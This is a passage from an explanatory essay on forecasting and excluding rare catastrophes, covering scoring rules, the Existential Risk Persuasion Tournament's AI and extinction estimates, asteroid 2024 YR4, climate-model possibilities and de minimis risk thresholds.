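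If the event has never happened, the forecaster has to add an assumption. A nuclear war between two nuclear powers has been possible since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By the 3/*n* rule, 77 years without one give an upper bound of about 4% a year. To get a point estimate, a forecaster might follow the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and assume at first that every yearly probability is equally plausible. After *n* years without a war, the chance of one in the next year is then 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/79, or about 1.3%. A forecaster who started out thinking such a war unlikely would get a lower estimate. Forecasters might also doubt that 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, belongs in the same reference class as next year.

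A forecaster can also break an outcome into steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. This helps show where forecasters disagree. The first chemist at the fuel laboratory, who put the risk at one in ten million, might estimate a one in 10,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the production line can reach the critical purity. If it can, she estimates a one in 1,000 chance that this block exceeds it. Her colleague estimates one in 100 for each step, or one in 10,000 overall. Their estimates differ tenfold for the block and a hundredfold for the calculation, so measuring the missing constant would address most of their disagreement.

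Multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to a disaster can give an estimate that is far too low. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, but the true figure may be much higher if whatever causes the early steps also makes the later ones nearly certain, or if some routes to disaster skip a step. Splitting a disaster into separate causes tends to raise the total, because people often give the parts probabilities that add up to more than the probability they gave the whole. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends diagrams of conditional steps for estimating tiny probabilities, and practice in checking that the numbers are consistent.

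When data are scarce, organisations often use structured expert judgement. In a Delphi study, a coordinator collects anonymous estimates and reasons from experts, shows everyone the results and lets them revise. The coordinator then combines the estimates, and the choice of method matters a good deal when they span several orders of magnitude. The ordinary average of the two chemists' estimates is about one in 20,000, while their geometric mean, the square root of the product, is about one in 300,000.

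Forecasting tournaments score predictions for accuracy. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four large geopolitical tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams looked for the best ways to draw out and combine the beliefs of crowds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team identified "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election.

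### Scoring a forecaster

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (*o* − *p*)². Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster can't expect to improve her score by misreporting her beliefs. If she believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is

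*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first term depends on her report, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and the review *Forecasting* (2020) says managers find them attractive for this reason.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gives. Suppose two forecasters give the chance of rain on each of 40 days, and it rains on 12 of them. The first says 30% every day. The second says 90% on ten days, and it rains on nine of them; she says 10% on the other thirty, and it rains on three. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is much use to someone planning a picnic. Her Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the first.

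Judging forecasters by calibration can make a useful one look worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that when most events in a set are improbable, a forecaster who repeats the base rate can be better calibrated than one who tries to tell the cases apart.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average score stays there however accurate their later forecasts are. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer this rule for existential risks because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

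### Why rare events defeat the scoreboard

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a probability of 1%, and another gives each 0.1%. If the first disaster doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Even 30 cases without a disaster would barely help to distinguish them, since the chance of such a record is 74% if the first forecaster is right and 97% if the second is. After 300 cases without a disaster, the chances are about 5% and 74%, which makes the record about 15 times as likely if the second forecaster is right. So it takes some 300 independent cases to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because there is no series of past cases to score and nobody would survive an extinction to score the forecasts.

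Mixing rare events with common ones makes the scores even less informative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50% and half with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who only repeats the base rates would score about 0.149. Predicting all the rare-event questions perfectly would improve this only to 0.125, while predicting all the common ones perfectly would improve it to 0.024.

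In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagined two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never gives a number below 1%. They calculated that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

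Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about a thousand such events would usually be enough to separate them under either rule. Earthquake scientists can collect that many by dividing a map into small cells. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tested scoring rules on simulated sets of 2,000 to 20,000 cells, each with a one in a thousand chance of an earthquake, and recommends checking before any data arrive whether the rule could distinguish the forecasts. Forecasts of human extinction can't be compared this way because there aren't a thousand independent events to score.

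Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers put skilled forecasters on separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. Feedback arrives in days instead of decades, and if everyone expects the others to look for the truth, doing the same is a sensible way to win. But a team can also win by predicting an error that everyone shares. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once one tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can aim for those.

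### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the largest tournament on these questions so far, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part from June to October 2022. The organisers wanted to know how likely each group thought various global disasters were, and whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

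Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the format in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed and revised them, first in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, they looked at what other teams had said. They explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

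The table gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100. For individual hazards, "experts" means specialists in that hazard.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
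| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The groups agreed almost exactly about natural disasters, for which there is a long geological record. Karger took this as a sign that experts do not simply give higher numbers for everything. The groups differed by a factor of seven or eight on risks with no such record. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

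Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence about the future as probability theory prescribes, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

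Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said he had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. Others wanted live conversations instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. Effective altruism is a movement much concerned with existential risk, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

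*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive format that the Forecasting Research Institute tried with 22 people. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the problem and understood each other's arguments by the end, but still barely converged. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, but even the best of these was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer over a longer period, giving chances of 40% and 30% that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome within a thousand years.

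Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The answers of experts and superforecasters probably shift less, but nobody has established how much less. Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts" on low-probability questions.

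### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

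The track record gives little guidance on whose extinction estimate to trust. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people who had done well on short-run questions held no consistent view about long-run risks, whether from AI or anything else. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that trends would continue, though the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

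The institute now surveys experts regularly. In the first report on its new panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), forecasters predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose "rapid", and the institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The predicted share is not that probability, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who thinks that figure only slightly more likely than others. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake.

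Panellists have since raised their expectations of AI. In spring 2026, they again rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average answer had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel also predicted how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The medians for experts and superforecasters were both about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new Anthropic model at just over three hours.

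The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
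|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimated risk in the rapid scenario is about twelve times as high by 2030 and five times as high by 2050 or 2100. Slowing AI down might not reduce the risk by the same factor, because a world in which progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where a government has slowed it. In 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 12%, but that survey questioned different people, so comparing it with the table doesn't show whether experts have become less worried.

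The panel considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters should learn within a reasonable time how accurate these forecasts are.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability estimate does not provide one. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for evidence.

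They consider three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate. The first is to appeal to past cases, but proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution reveal little about whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory, as physicists can for some natural hazards, but no such theory covers technology and governance. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster might ask people to trust her judgement because of her record, but the record cannot show whether she exaggerates tiny risks.

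Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score may also push estimates up, because a forecaster's score suffers badly if she gives too low a probability to something that happens. Under a proper scoring rule such as this one, an uncertain forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her mean estimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote, although they infer that she should choose the high end of her range. The mean can still be misleading. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, she should report about 5%, and readers will not learn that she considers a negligible risk just as plausible as a large one.

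Forecasters have several replies. Karger argues that politicians who debate AI risk already assume it is either large enough to matter or too small to matter, and that published estimates make those assumptions explicit. He compares the estimates to surveys of economists' inflation expectations. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if the uncertainty is so great, they could be confident that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* the risk of extinction.

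Changes in an estimate can also be informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Forecasters had no neat reference class for that event either, but troop movements and diplomatic statements gave them new evidence every week, and the question had a clear answer within months.

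The critics have a strong case against relying on any particular number. A minister who treats 3% like a figure from an insurer's tables has misunderstood it, and Karger agrees that officials find it hard to rely on a "black box number". However, an unreliable estimate is not evidence that the risk is low. The government still has to decide what to do, and leaving AI unrestricted is one of its choices.

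Later results have also weakened one of Narayanan and Kapoor's secondary claims. They suggested that anyone using the tournament's estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters, because specialists tend to predict less well. On the questions that have since resolved, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were further off about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects instead of extinction, and Narayanan co-wrote the 2025 panel report. Forecasters also got many questions on those subjects wrong, but their forecasts could be checked against what happened.

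### What an estimate can do that exclusion cannot

An exclusion test has only two results. Judged against the fuel laboratory's standard of one in a million, all three of the tournament's extinction risks, from AI, nuclear war and natural causes, fail. The superforecasters' medians make AI about five times as dangerous as nuclear war and nearly a hundred times as dangerous as natural causes. The experts put the three in the same order. If everyone had exaggerated all three by the same factor, this order would still be right, so a ranking can be useful even when the individual numbers are not. (It would not survive if people exaggerated AI alone, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.)

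Policymakers also need to compare precautions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock imagine an official who faces a 10% risk of a biological disaster by 2100. With ordinary expert advice, she chooses a policy that reduces the risk to 8%, and with better forecasting methods, she chooses one that reduces it to 5.7%. Neither policy comes close to ruling out the disaster, but if a billion lives are at stake, the second saves 23 million more on average. They say the effect sizes are guesses, but without some estimate the official has no basis for choosing between the policies. In a footnote, they describe an abandoned collaboration between Tetlock and the essayist Nassim Taleb, who favoured making institutions robust to extreme events over predicting them. Tetlock objected that such protection is expensive, so people need probabilities to decide which risks to protect against first.

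An estimate can also reflect partial progress. If a new safety system cuts the chance of a disaster from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the estimate can fall tenfold even though the risk is still too high to pass a one-in-a-million test. An upper bound can fall too, but it depends on what people can demonstrate, so it may not change when a precaution works, and it may fall because someone ran more tests, even if the risk stayed the same.

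### When a forecast becomes an exclusion

Forecasting works better for asteroids than for any other hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how scientists estimate the overall risk. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

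Astronomers estimated the probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 by calculating many orbits that fitted their observations. Gravity determines whether each orbit meets the Earth, so the probability of an impact is the share that do, with more weight on the orbits that fit best. In February 2025 the probability reached about 3%.

A simplified case shows why astronomers could not tell in advance which way the forecast would move. Suppose the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 420,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so it takes up 3% of the line. New observations then rule out half the line. If the Earth is in the half that remains, the probability of impact doubles to 6%, and otherwise it drops to zero. These outcomes are equally likely beforehand and average 3%, so an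 astronomer has no reason to change her forecast before the new data arrive.

The real asteroid's probability of impact fell to a few thousandths of 1% within about a week of its peak, and measurements in 2026 eliminated the remaining probability. Astronomers excluded the impact without switching methods, by refining their forecast until none of the orbits that fitted the data reached the Earth. This worked because the theory of gravity is extremely well tested, the list of possible paths was complete, and each night of observation could eliminate some of them. The 22 people who debated AI risk had no comparable measurement to wait for.

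## Which possibilities have to be excluded

Astronomers could rule out an impact by 2024 YR4 because they had a complete list of the paths it might take. Nobody has such a list for most catastrophes, and people can always imagine more ways one might happen. A safety office that had to refute every story about how the new fuel might destroy the city would never finish, but if it considered only demonstrated dangers, it might miss a real one that nobody had demonstrated yet. Threshold reasoning therefore needs a rule for which possibilities count. Some proposed rules depend on the evidence that a disaster could happen at all, while others let people ignore anything improbable enough.

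### Prediction without probabilities

The philosopher Gregor Betz worked on this problem for climate science, where he thought reliable probabilities were often unavailable. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), he argued that scientists face a dilemma if they sort outcomes only into the possible and the impossible. If they call an outcome possible only once they have demonstrated that it is, they will overlook dangers nobody has studied, but if they call every outcome possible until they have refuted it, they will have to warn of almost anything. His scheme therefore has three categories, illustrated here with Antarctic ice.

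| Status of the outcome | Example | What a planner may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have shown that it is consistent with what they know | A floating ice shelf breaks up within weeks, as the Larsen B shelf did | It can happen, so plans should allow for it |
| Scientists have shown that it is inconsistent with what they know | Antarctic ice raises the sea by 100 metres, although it holds only enough water for about 58 | Plans can leave it out, unless the knowledge behind the refutation changes |
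| Someone has stated it, but nobody has settled whether it is consistent | Collapsing ice cliffs raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100 | It is neither a demonstrated danger nor an excluded one |

Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, traces the argument over a possible runaway collapse of ice cliffs. Floating shelves hold back the ice on land. If the shelves break up, they may leave tall cliffs that collapse and expose further cliffs behind them. In 2016 the modellers Robert DeConto and David Pollard reported that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, while estimates that left out this process reached at most 0.45 metres. They had assumed that cliffs taller than about 90 metres would collapse. In 2019 another team calculated that if the shelf takes days or weeks to disappear, only cliffs taller than about 540 metres would collapse. In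 2020 a group that included DeConto and Pollard could "neither confirm nor exclude" the process as a main cause of ice loss.

Science has neither proven that the outcome is a threat nor ruled it out, so officials and their opponents can't claim either. Such an outcome is a reason for more research, and perhaps for sea walls that engineers can raise later. Betz acknowledged that his scheme fits poorly with the standard rules for rational decisions.

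His test for a demonstrated possibility is also strict. The outcome has to be consistent with everything people know, and a simulation cannot establish that by itself, because climate models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false. Katzav objects that nobody can check an outcome against everything known. Katzav would instead call an outcome possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how that part of the world basically works. Unlike a two-equation model of the ice ages, a global climate model can supply such knowledge, because it is built on the physics of moving fluids and tested against observations.

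### Should possibilities replace probabilities?

Betz and Katzav would prefer climate scientists to report most predictions from complex models as possibilities. Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that this would discard real knowledge. Every scientific model contains false assumptions, but a model can still predict some things well. Astronomers who treat planets as points get the planets' densities badly wrong but still predict how they move. Climate models dating back to the 1970s have done well at predicting how temperature responds to greenhouse gases.

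Dethier also points to studies of how much past warming humans have caused. Scientists use climate models to work out the pattern of warming and cooling that each cause would produce at different heights in the atmosphere. They then find the mix of causes that best fits the observations. If the models showed only what is possible, scientists could conclude from these studies only that humans may have warmed the planet.

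His other objection is that a list of simulated possibilities ends with the most extreme simulation, so it can miss more extreme outcomes. Suppose the results of a set of models are spread just as the true probabilities are. The chance that none of *n* models produces an outcome with a 5% probability is 0.95ⁿ, so it takes fourteen models to have even odds of including it. For years, the results of real sets of models were more tightly bunched than this, so more models would have been needed. A probability curve fitted to the results has tails that extend beyond them, which gives at least a rough idea of the extremes.

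Katzav replies in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that his complaint is about what scientists can infer from models, not about false assumptions as such. He thinks scientists usually can't tell what a model's successes imply about its uncertain predictions, because their main tool for working that out is the model itself. Around 2010, for example, leading models could simulate a collapse this century of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. But scientists had to add about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. If all the models share such an error, a curve fitted to their results will also have it, including in its tails.

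A low probability can also obscure how little is known. Geologists can give a low probability to a supervolcanic eruption by 2100 because they know such eruptions are rare. If climate scientists gave the same probability to a large rise in sea level from collapsing ice cliffs, readers would not learn that nobody knows whether such a rise is possible. Katzav prefers possibility theory, which gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. The degree for "A or B" is the higher of the two degrees instead of their sum. If one model has already shown that an outcome is fully possible, nine more that agree add nothing, so models that share a flaw cannot create false confidence by agreeing.

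Dethier's argument is more convincing for past warming, where scientists can check the models against measurements. Katzav's worry is more serious for extremes that nobody has observed, which are the cases that matter for exclusion. On either view, scientists cannot rule out an outcome just because no model produced it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already makes some allowance for this. For several quantities, it has described the range covering 90% of the models' results as only "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66%.

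### When a harm is a "real possibility"

Defenders of the precautionary principle, which calls for protection against serious harm before scientists are certain of it, need a similar rule. They agree that the principle should apply only to real possibilities, but some also reserve it for cases without probabilities. Without probabilities, it is hard to see how anyone could tell a real danger from a fantasy.

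One answer is that the probabilities in such cases exist but are unclear. Any evidence that makes a harm worth considering could in principle support a rough range, such as a 1 to 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet is already unstable. A harm is then a real possibility if the evidence for it passes some minimum, after allowing for how trustworthy that evidence is. The evidence is stronger if scientists understand the mechanism, have several independent lines of evidence or know of a historical precedent. Severity matters only after the harm has passed the minimum, when a worse harm justifies precautions on weaker evidence. The theory that 5G phone networks cause mass illness doesn't pass the minimum, so it is excluded however severe the illness would be.

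On this account, the analyst multiplies the probability by the chance that the evidence behind it is sound. If a model gives an 18% chance that the ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and the model has a 60% chance of being sound, the result is about 11%. Critics object that shakier evidence then justifies less caution, when it ought to justify more. Defenders reply that doubts should affect the choice of the worst realistic case. If the evidence suggests that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century, doubts about that evidence might raise the worst realistic case to two metres. Once the analyst has settled on two metres, weaker evidence for that outcome does make it less realistic.

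This reply is incomplete because multiplication leaves out the chance of a collapse if the model is unsound, which is the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments. If that chance were 30%, it would add 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points, and doubt about the model would have raised the probability of collapse from 18% to about 23%. Anyone who wants to exclude the collapse has to bound this term as well.

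### Ignoring what is improbable enough

Regulators often use a simpler filter called a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a decision-maker may ignore an outcome. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) gives many examples from American regulation. In one, the Environmental Protection Agency does not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site that adds less than one in a million to a heavily exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer. Engineers have designed many levees to withstand only floods up to the "100-year" level, which floodwater has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. Over 70 years, the chance of at least one flood above that level is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%, which is far higher than the one-in-a-million threshold for lifetime cancer risk.

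Adler argues that a perfectly rational regulator would not need such a threshold, because they would weigh every outcome by its probability, whether that probability was above or below one in a million. Real regulators have limited time, so they need shortcuts. For instance, they could not consider every possible curve relating the dose of a chemical to its effect, because there are infinitely many. But Adler found no good method for telling which thresholds save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause.

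Probability thresholds also face a partition problem, because the result depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose the safety office ignores any danger below one in a million, and the new fuel has a 1 in 100,000 chance of poisoning the city. That is ten times too high to ignore. The chemists then submit a report listing a hundred separate pathways to the disaster, each a different combination of impurity and heating fault, and each with a chance of 1 in 10 million. The total is still

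100 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵

but every pathway is now ten times below the line. An official who works down the list can cross out all hundred, though nobody has made the fuel any safer.

Describing outcomes in more detail makes the problem worse. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, considers a householder who wants to drill into a wall that might contain asbestos. The householder could distinguish millions of exact mixtures of dust that the drill might release, including harmless ones. The probability of each would fall below the threshold, so he would have no outcomes left to consider.

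People can also divide a risk by victim. A policy that is certain to kill one unknown person out of ten million gives each of them a one in ten million chance of death. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that any de minimis principle will either lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the certain death of one person, or be unusable by people with ordinary abilities and information.

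The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the total probability of the disaster across all pathways. An exclusion argument then succeeds if the upper bounds on all the pathways add up to less than the threshold, because the total probability can't exceed that sum, though it may be lower. With a hundred pathways and a threshold of one in a million, the bounds must average less than one in 100 million. The argument must also cover every pathway or include a bound on the total probability of those it omits. This still doesn't settle how to group separate disasters. If a thousand laboratories each run a one in a million risk of poisoning a city, the chance that at least one does so is about one in a thousand.

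### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith would let people ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, given the evidence. If a man drives to the shops to buy painkillers for a friend and kills someone on the way, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes, so Smith thinks he may ignore that risk when he decides to go. If the man enters an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket in a billion means death, and that ticket is drawn, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to be drawn. Smith thinks he may never ignore this risk, even if it is smaller than the risk of a fatal crash.

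In the formal theory, each outcome has a degree of abnormality, from 0 for a normal outcome to infinity for an impossible one. The decision-maker may drop every outcome above a chosen degree and weigh the rest by probability as usual. The degree for "A or B" is the lower of the degrees for A and B, because explaining either one is enough to explain "A or B". If blue asbestos and brown asbestos would each be abnormal enough to ignore, so would asbestos of either colour. The chemists therefore can't exclude a danger that counts by splitting it into a hundred pathways, though they may be able to exclude some of the pathways.

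However, a danger may not count even when it is quite probable. Smith gives the example of a damaged roof that rests on twenty supports and will fall if any one of them fails. Each support has passed careful tests, so its failure would be abnormal, and by the rule for "or" the collapse of the roof would be abnormal too. Yet if each support had an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof would have an 18% chance of collapsing. A reactor with thousands of tested parts poses the same problem on a larger scale. Smith left the problem unsolved in 2022, but argues in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) that reinterpreting the theory can partly answer critics who say that risks add up.

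Lundgren and Stefánsson object to the theory on other grounds. Suppose two playground paints are identical, except that one would cause cancer in a child with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. If the condition is abnormal enough to ignore, the theory ranks the paints as equal, although one is never better than the other and sometimes worse. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, suggests breaking such ties by choosing the option that does better when all outcomes are considered. That works if the paints cost the same. If the safer one cost a penny more, there would be no tie to break, and the theory would permit the harmful paint.

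Lundgren and Stefánsson also point out that some abnormal diseases are deadly but cheap to treat. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when she books a holiday. If she finds a bite, her having the disease would need much less explanation, and she may have to consider it.

Extreme dangers are harder to deal with, since the worst outcomes may also be the most abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson's example is building material that gives off very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith replies that a high level would not be abnormal just because the average is low, though it might be if the material had passed a thorough test. But he accepts that his theory lets people ignore some extreme outcomes, and he thinks it should. For example, driving past diplomatic buildings on the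 way to the shops slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. If a shopper had to weigh that possibility, it could outweigh the distance or the prices.

His test fits one feature of exclusion arguments well. A runaway reaction might need no special explanation before the fuel laboratory shows that its production line can't reach the critical purity, but afterwards it would need one, such as a faulty gauge. However, an argument with a 1% chance of being wrong could also make the disaster abnormal in this sense, and a 1% chance of poisoning a city is far too high to ignore.

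### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has unpleasant results when the stakes are large enough. Francis describes their main example in *Summary*, a short guide to their paper. A person with one year to live can exchange it for a ticket that will probably give her ten years but may kill her at once. If her chance of surviving is 99.9%, two tickets give her a 0.999² chance of a hundred years, three a 0.999³ chance of a thousand, and so on. Each extra ticket multiplies her expected years of life by 9.99, so each looks worth taking. But if every step is an improvement, 50,000 tickets are better than none, even though they would leave her about two chances in 10²² of surviving.

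Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory "reckless" if it accepts gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and "timid" if it sometimes refuses a slightly riskier option no matter how much that option offers. The only alternative to both is to accept that a series of improvements can leave you no better off than when you started. For example, each extra ticket could be worth taking even though 50,000 tickets are no better than none.

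Timidity seems less sensible when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose someone will draw one of 1,000 numbered balls. Under plan A, 1,000 people survive if the number is 501 or lower. Under plan B, a million survive if it is 500 or lower. A timid theory must prefer the plan with slightly better odds in some case of this kind, so assume it prefers plan A here. Now suppose that if the number is 500 or lower, a stranger in another galaxy will save 1,000 of these people whichever plan you choose. Your own choice is then between saving 1,000 people if the number is exactly 501 and saving 999,000 if it is 500 or lower. Plan B is plainly better, and it would still be better if your choice saved the same numbers of people but the stranger saved no one. Yet the timid theory prefers plan A when the stranger helps, so its advice depends on events in another galaxy that you cannot affect.

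A reckless person would give up any finite life for the smallest chance of an infinite one. Some philosophers still think this side of the dilemma is easier to defend. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one are untenable.

A de minimis threshold gives the ticket-buyer little protection. Suppose she values every year equally and ignores chances below one in a million. Her chance of surviving 13,808 tickets is just above that threshold, so she still counts it and takes them all, though she is almost certain to die. She refuses only the next ticket, which would take her chance below the threshold. Under Smith's theory, she would not refuse even that ticket, because the tickets work like a lottery and her survival would need no special explanation.

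Kent's standard for colliders shows how large stakes can dominate a decision about safety. His limit on the acceptable probability of disaster became ten million times stricter once he counted future generations. Assuming a longer or more populous future can lower the limit further, until no safety argument could meet it and any story about a disaster would be enough to close the collider. A fixed limit prevents this, but it sets the same limit for a risk to the whole human future as for a risk to a single city.

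## When a bound is enough to decide and when an estimate is needed

People can set a probability threshold for taking a precaution by comparing its cost with the loss it would prevent. Unlike a fixed threshold, this one depends on the stakes. The comparison also shows how accurately people need to know the probability before they decide.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would completely prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss *L*. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the precaution saves *pL* on average. It is worth its cost when

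*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is the break-even probability, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected benefit of a precaution equals its cost.

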